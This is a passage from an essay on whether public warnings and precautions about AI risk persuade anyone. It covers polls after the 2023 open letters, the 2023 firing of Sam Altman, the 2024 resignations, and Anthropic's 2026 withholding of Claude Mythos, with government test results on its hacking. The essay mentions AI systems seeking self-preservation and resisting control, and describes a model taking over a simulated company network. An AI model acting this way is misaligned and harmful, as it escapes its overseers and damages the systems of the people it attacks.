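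In June, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at an average of 26%, but a minority who gave very large numbers raised that average. Half said about 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. Agreement did not require much belief in the danger, since a person who thinks the chance is 1% can still reasonably call reducing it a global priority.

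The change was clearer in Britain, where the share of people naming AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% to 17%. It was 5% when YouGov (2023) first asked, in 2016. No other cause gained between February 2022 and the time of the extinction statement, so people had not become more pessimistic in general. But the share who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime did not rise, staying between 9% and 11%.

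Support for policy rose more than belief in the risk. The share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%. ChatGPT may partly explain both this increase and the rise to 17%.

The letters did little to make AI a priority for the public. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023. Two years later, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote that messages about extinction had still not produced sustained mobilisation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The authors work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, but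 their finding does not obviously suit people who worry about catastrophe.

### What happens when people hear the argument

National polls cannot show which respondents have heard a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory dealt with this problem by asking its 300 participants about a pause before and after showing them a news item. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants to shut down AI development altogether. Support for a pause by the labs rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium from 22% to 35%.

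The exception was Fox News, where fewer people said yes afterwards. This might be an early sign of the partisan split in YouGov's American series, but each group had only 50 people, so one person changing their mind moved the result by two percentage points. The sample also leaned towards educated liberals, as a commenter pointed out, and the Observatory did not reweight it. More seriously, there was no comparison group that was shown something else. People who have just watched an expert argue for a pause can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and the second question came too soon to show whether the change would last.

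A survey at Harvard in March 2026 has similar strengths and weaknesses. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then took questions and objections, for about an hour in all. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

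The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people had to choose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who had read or heard little about the subject moved most, with 9 of 15 raising their answer and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it.

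The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke they already gave ten times the median estimate of AI researchers. Soares was also one of the two authors of the paper, which measured his own persuasiveness. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is interesting, since both groups heard the same talk and could have felt pressure to agree with it. If the difference holds more widely, open letters should have the most effect on people who have never thought about the question, and that effect should shrink with each letter as fewer such people remain.

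However, the Harvard audience and the Observatory's participants were mostly reacting to arguments. Neither study compared people who knew about a public sacrifice with people who did not, so neither can show whether, for example, resigning from Google made Hinton's warnings more convincing.

### AI researchers before and after the letters

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with nearly identical questions since 2016. Its 2022 survey, before the 2023 letters, had 738 respondents, and its October 2023 survey, after them, had 2,778. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that the median probability of human extinction or something comparably bad was at least 5% in every survey, whichever version of the question respondents saw.

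*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) shows that researchers did change their forecasts of when AI would match human performance, moving them between one and five decades closer in those fourteen months. Progress in AI seems to have impressed them a good deal, but their typical estimate of the danger stayed about the same. This counts against the letters having had a large effect on researchers in either direction.

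The comparison is imperfect because in 2023 AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, up from two the year before, so the respondents were a somewhat different group. A median can also stay the same while opinions change, especially when many people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's focus on speculative dangers. Some suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part, but Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median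 of 5%.

The researchers were much less keen on slowing down than the public was. In the October 2023 survey, according to The Decoder, 27% were happy with the current pace and the rest were split fairly evenly between faster and slower, though 15.6% wanted AI to develop much faster, three times as many as wanted it much slower. An open letter had asked for an immediate halt seven months earlier, but few of the people best placed to carry one out wanted anything so drastic.

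Grace repeated the survey in 2024, which could have shown whether opinion changed after the excitement of 2023 had passed, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey remains the usual benchmark, including in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Researchers seem to have become more cautious since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. By then, they had seen three more years of both rapid progress and warnings.

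*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstated them.

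Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The warnings made no clear difference. With only 87 people left by that stage, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the random assignment and comparison passage make this a better test than the Harvard survey. The result is similar to that from the ten Harvard experts.

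Field suspects that sceptics are often just unfamiliar with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek things like self-preservation, and those who knew least about it were the least worried. But the correlation was weak, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, you would also expect the passages to have had a larger effect.

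### Backlash and the charge of distraction

Critics attacked the letters for different reasons. The investor and AI entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, quoted in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, accused those who wrote the pause letter of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Others said the signatories exaggerated what current AI could do and so helped advertise it. There seems to be no poll on whether people trusted the signatories less afterwards, so Hoffman's claim about credibility remains the impression of one well-connected person.

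The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that focusing on hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention.

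In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, some read about immediate harms, some read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

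The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. The only real hint that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In all conditions, people thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

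The crowding-out claim therefore looks wrong about ordinary people's worries. Buolamwini's version is about institutions, and having people read headlines for a few minutes cannot settle whether it is true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

Events in late 2023 give some support to both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August, more than twice its largest earlier grant. But at the UK's AI summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic ones, and the fourth covered democracy and civil rights. The organisers said that other international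 bodies were already dealing with present harms. Nobody can say how much attention or money those harms would have received without the letters.

Critics often blame talk of existential risk for the boom in AI investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the boom and the alarm.

### From the letters to the UK summit

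Defenders of the letters say their influence on governments matters more than the fact that no pause followed. Within days of the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars". He said the government was looking at the issue very carefully.

His comparison with pandemics and nuclear wars echoes the statement's wording, so it is unusually easy to trace how the warning reached a head of government. The comparison shows that he had noticed the warning and felt he had to answer it, but not that he believed it.

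Six months after the pause letter, Axios judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer battle. It said the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The White House had persuaded technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules, and Britain was about to hold its summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, told Axios that the British process was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI, a more modest goal than the six-month halt he had originally asked for.

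The order of events fits the defenders' account, but it would also fit if ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed governments by themselves. The letters probably influenced what governments talked about more than whether they acted. Officials who had only seen a surprisingly good chatbot might well have held a summit on jobs or misinformation, but it is harder to see why they would have devoted most of its discussions of risk to catastrophe. Aguirre dismissed the White House commitments as "not nearly up to the task" and hoped that Congress would pass binding rules in 2024, but it did not.

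## The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

Two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board never said it had acted out of fear of AI, and later evidence mainly supports a different reason. Many commentators assumed that fear was the motive, which would make the firing a far more drastic precaution than signing a letter.

### Five days

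A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that the other three were independent. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank.

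On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman with a few minutes' warning. They said in a statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

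Investors could not vote the directors out, but they could put pressure on them in other ways. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, received almost no notice of the firing. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, so OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment. That day 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because the firing had endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the staff thought AI was.

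Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The board had meanwhile appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Even Shear seems not to have known the full case against Altman. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers also joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside law firm had investigated the affair.

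### Was it a precaution?

The law firm, WilmerHale, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

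This summary calls for some caution because OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes, and because Taylor and Summers, who led the committee that commissioned it, had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back. But the main finding agrees with what the directors who fired him have said.

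Toner gave her fullest public account in a May 2024 podcast, which the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* reproduces in part. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied to the board. By her account, the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and Altman had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. A commenter on the post replied that OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a minor release, so perhaps nobody thought it worth reporting. Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible to know how well they worked.

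If she is right about the safety processes, her account and WilmerHale's are compatible. The directors thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them if a model was dangerous, and they could have thought this without believing that any particular model was.

More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The main participants testified under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever in October 2025 described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved.

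One section of the memo was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from an internal safety board. Murati testified about what appears to be the same episode. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

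Altman denied the accusation of dishonesty. He told the court in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman lied.

The testimony does give some support to the story of a coup by people afraid of AI. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival that strongly emphasized safety, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the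 talks soon ended.

At the trial, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). McCauley spoke of doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner, however, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026).

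The evidence suggests that the directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and that some of them cared more about this than an ordinary board would have because they expected AI to become very powerful. A board with no interest in AI risk might have kept him or acted more slowly. The firing counts as a visible precautionary action mainly because so many people believed it was one.

### Blame without an argument

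Because the board stayed silent, others guessed at its motive. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* argued that if there had been no misconduct, the reason was fear of AI. News reports encouraged the same interpretation by saying that a research advance called Q* had alarmed some staff shortly before the firing. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was really an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". EA stands for effective altruism, a charitable movement to which some directors had links, and "decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.

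Armstrong's "if" matters, because he did not know the motive either. People who sign an open letter say what they fear, so readers can judge whether the fear is reasonable. OpenAI's directors described no such fear to the public. Someone who believed the coup story concluded that people worried about AI had nearly wrecked a successful company, but heard no reason to share their worry. Someone who believed the board's own statement concluded that a chief executive may have been dishonest, which is about as likely whether or not AI is dangerous. The firing provided little evidence about the danger in either case, but the coup story could easily reduce trust in the people who warn about it.

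The way the directors prepared may partly explain the silence. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Secrecy may have been the only way to reach a vote, but it also meant that almost nobody outside the group had heard the complaints when the announcement came. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, yet he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

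The reasons eventually came out in the podcast, the deposition and the trial. By the time Toner spoke at length, Altman had been back in charge for six months.

### What the public and elites made of it

YouGov asked its question about AI and human extinction on 20 November, three days after the firing and on the same day as the staff letter. In that poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%, compared with 46% in April. There is therefore no sign that the firing made more people worry. A three-point fall is about the most that chance alone would usually produce.

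This does not prove that the firing had no effect. The previous reading was seven months old, and nobody knows what the figure was on 16 November. The published numbers would be the same if concern had drifted down to 40% by then and the firing had raised it by three points, or if concern had risen during the autumn and the firing had pushed it back down. Three days is also not long for news about a company's board to reach people who don't follow business news.

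GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that the firing caused the year's largest burst of cable news coverage of OpenAI or Altman, though business channels generally covered OpenAI and Altman more than general news channels did. Even in 2026, many people in the San Francisco Bay Area jury pool did not know who Altman was before the trial, according to the Associated Press. No poll appears to have asked Americans why they thought the board had fired him, or whether they had less trust afterwards in people who warn about AI.

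The reaction among journalists and investors was easier to see, and much of it was directed at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members regard AI as a grave danger. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement. The news site Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to it, and joked that its followers "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes this and questions whether the movement was at fault.

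The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* that the "real story" might be the directors' concerns about AI safety. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, likewise blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Khosla and Armstrong were both enthusiasts for fast technological progress, so their comments are not evidence that anyone who had taken AI risk seriously stopped doing so.

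Effective altruism already had a poor reputation before the firing. Its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud two weeks before Altman lost his job. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened with a parallel between Altman and Bankman-Fried and thought it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular. He may well have been right, but a later fall in its popularity would be hard to attribute to OpenAI's board because the fraud case was so recent.

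Stanusch and Rogers (2026) published the one detailed study of the online reaction, *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*. They collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and about 1,700 posts on X between mid-November 2023 and January 2024, mapped which hashtags and accounts appeared together, and read samples from the main clusters. On LinkedIn they found three dominant themes: longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), which appeared alongside talk of AGI and existential risk; praise of Altman as a lone genius; and a habit of acknowledging regulation while resisting it.

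The firing got people in the industry to talk about existential risk, but many of them also celebrated Altman. The study can't show that anyone changed their mind, because it has no comparable set of posts from before the firing and people on LinkedIn write partly to impress employers.

### The resignations of 2024

The firing also changed who was left inside OpenAI to argue for caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left at the end of 2024, when OpenAI dissolved her team.

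Two earlier departures attracted more attention. Jan Leike and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team together. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Both men resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" for a company, so his departure should not count as a protest.

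Unlike the board in November, Leike said publicly what he thought was wrong, in terms that other researchers could check against their own experience. He gave up a senior job at OpenAI, but he joined Anthropic later that month, so his sacrifice was probably modest.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press reports valued it at roughly $1.7 million.

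In the end he kept his equity. After journalists revealed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released former employees from the promise. This doesn't weaken his refusal as a signal, because its strength depends on how much he expected to lose when he decided. He also decided privately, weeks before the story became public, so he is less likely to have been seeking publicity.

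The firing cost, or threatened to cost, far more money, but most of it belonged to other people. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and some of their reputation, but it is not clear that they expected to, since WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen the turmoil. Sutskever had a large stake, worth about $7 billion by May 2026, but he testified that he had not worried about losing it, and he changed sides within three days. Onlookers could learn very little about the directors' sincerity from losses that the directors had not expected or that would have fallen on others.

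Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of what he owned to stay free to explain himself. Someone who thought the danger was invented would be unlikely to do that, but someone who was just furious with OpenAI might. His choice is therefore stronger evidence that he distrusted the company than that AI could cause a catastrophe. But he said he distrusted OpenAI because of the danger, and he had seen its work from inside.

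It is hard to say how many people he persuaded. The next YouGov reading, in December 2024, was only 36%, so there is no sign that the resignations alarmed the general public. He did gain an audience among elites. In June 2024 he helped organise an open letter in which thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks. He later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapidly improving AI that the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read. Vance may have been interested in the forecast without knowing about the equity.

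### A setback for the warnings, or a case for law?

The directors most concerned about AI lost their seats after the firing, and Altman returned with the public backing of nearly all his staff. Critics also gained an example of AI safety advocates doing something drastic and failing to explain it. People who think the episode set back the case for AI risk can point to these losses of power and of trust in the people giving the warnings. But the polls don't show that the firing reduced belief in the danger, and there is no evidence of a public backlash in the sense used here.

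Others concluded that companies can't be left to supervise themselves. OpenAI had given its directors legal authority to put the mission ahead of profit, and when they used it, employees and investors reversed the decision in five days. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* said the non-profit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites Altman's return as evidence that governance arrangements are unsound if outsiders can put them under such pressure. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies and a major donor to work on AI risk, said the world should not rely on such voluntary schemes.

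This argument is sound but limited. The affair shows that the board could not enforce its judgement, which is equally worrying whether the judgement was good or bad, but it does not show that the board was right about Altman. The Institute of Art and Ideas' *We need to democratize AI* made the opposite objection, that four directors could make such a decision while explaining themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". A law could address both complaints by giving an outside body the power to inspect companies and requiring it to publish its reasons.

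The argument also does not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the EU's AI Act, said during the crisis that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders. The EU had been preparing the Act's binding rules since 2021, so the firing gave him a good example but probably did not change his mind. Britain's competition authority responded by asking whether Microsoft had gained too much control over OpenAI, which is a concern about market power.

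Toner and McCauley themselves argued for AI legislation in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept the pair's claims about events at OpenAI. That September, Toner testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside a former OpenAI researcher, so she still had legislators' attention after losing her board seat. Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law as a result. In 2025, California passed a law protecting employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but this has more to do with what happened to Kokotajlo than to the board.

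## Models held back from release in 2026

When Anthropic withheld a model in April 2026, it published its reasons, and within weeks a government institute and a major software maker had tested its main claim themselves. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, gave the public no reasons that anyone could check when they fired Altman. The Anthropic case is therefore a good test of whether evidence makes a precaution more believable.

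### What Anthropic withheld

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Its existence leaked in late March, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They and more than forty other organisations could use the model to repair important software before attackers found the flaws. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

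In its *System Card* (2026), a technical report issued the same day, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from Mythos remained low. It had restricted the model largely because of its hacking skills, and its own policy on catastrophic risks had not required this. Anthropic did warn in the report that current methods might fail to control much more advanced systems. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers should pay more attention to that problem and should ask what a capable model does when someone gives it a hard goal and some autonomy. But a person could accept everything Anthropic said about Mythos and hacking without becoming more worried about extinction.

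Access widened quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, for defensive security work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5; selected partners, through Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after a US government order |
| 26 June–1 July | Access returned, first for some American organisations |
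| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a separate AI system detects that a Fable user is asking about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after finding that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. An Anthropic executive told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident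 in its safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough. Perhaps it had hoped for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones that also blocked many harmless requests. It had also said in late May that it expected a general release within weeks, so the decision was not sudden. Still, anyone who already distrusted the company would find the timing suspicious.

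Anthropic's condition in April for releasing the model was that the dangerous requests be blocked, and the version it released was supposed to block them. The release therefore does not show that the April restriction was a false alarm. This differs from the case of GPT-2, where OpenAI eventually published the same model it had held back.

### The charge of marketing

The model's name did not help the company's case. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, Malik (2026) found it a strange choice for a company that justifies its existence by the need for someone to tell the truth about AI, since a mythos, in the oldest sense of the word, is a story people receive rather than verify.

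Many people recalled GPT-2. Within a day, a programmers' forum was discussing an old article about it, under the heading *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026). One commenter said that if they were trying to sell their technology to corporations, they too would call it too dangerous for anyone but selected corporations. Others thought OpenAI had been right in 2019, because cheap machine-written text had since flooded the internet. InfoQ (2026) describes a similar discussion on Reddit. The memory of GPT-2 clearly made some people doubt Anthropic, but by 2026 people no longer agreed on whether GPT-2 had been a false alarm.

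Some also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* notes that the company had already capped the use of its existing models. The June launch gives this some support. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity. If Anthropic could not have served many customers in April anyway, it gave up less by turning them away, so the restriction was a weaker costly signal. However, a company that was only short of computing power could have set a high price and sold to anyone willing to pay it, without limiting its partners to security work.

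Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Claude Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", but he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He still concluded that governments should oversee releases, because outsiders can't tell justified fear from advertising. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it.

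### What outsiders could check

The cynical observer in the worked example learned nothing when a company withheld a model, because the company might have done so for publicity anyway. An independent test avoids this problem. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood explained, the UK's AI Security Institute had to find out whether Mythos was much better at hacking, not judge Anthropic's motives. It could compare the model with others it had tested since 2023.

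The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

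These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but they did not show that it could break into a well-run bank. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unbeaten one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first network could be luck. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at about the level of the first Mythos Preview. Anthropic had warned that such abilities would spread, and they were spreading fast, so withholding one company's model could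 not give defenders much time.

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model had helped it fix 22. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the new number extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla's own account was less dramatic than Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was in speed and quantity. Some of the 271 flaws would not have let an attacker in on their own.

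Sceptics found weaknesses in the evidence too. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview turned Firefox flaws into working attacks 72.4% of the time, but nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. Without them, the figure fell below 5%. An outside group also found that all eight open-source models it tried could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. That result does less to weaken Anthropic's evidence if someone had already pointed the models to the right code, since finding that code is most of the difficulty.

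Most of the flaws remained secret because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. By early June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 that they considered serious. In September the security researcher Patrick Garrity calculated that 10% of the discovered flaws had been disclosed to the public or to anyone who could fix them, and that less than 1% had a fix. Anthropic partly addressed this secrecy by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the details of each flaw. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anybody can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them when it published the hash. Until then, nobody can use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is.

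### Who changed their mind

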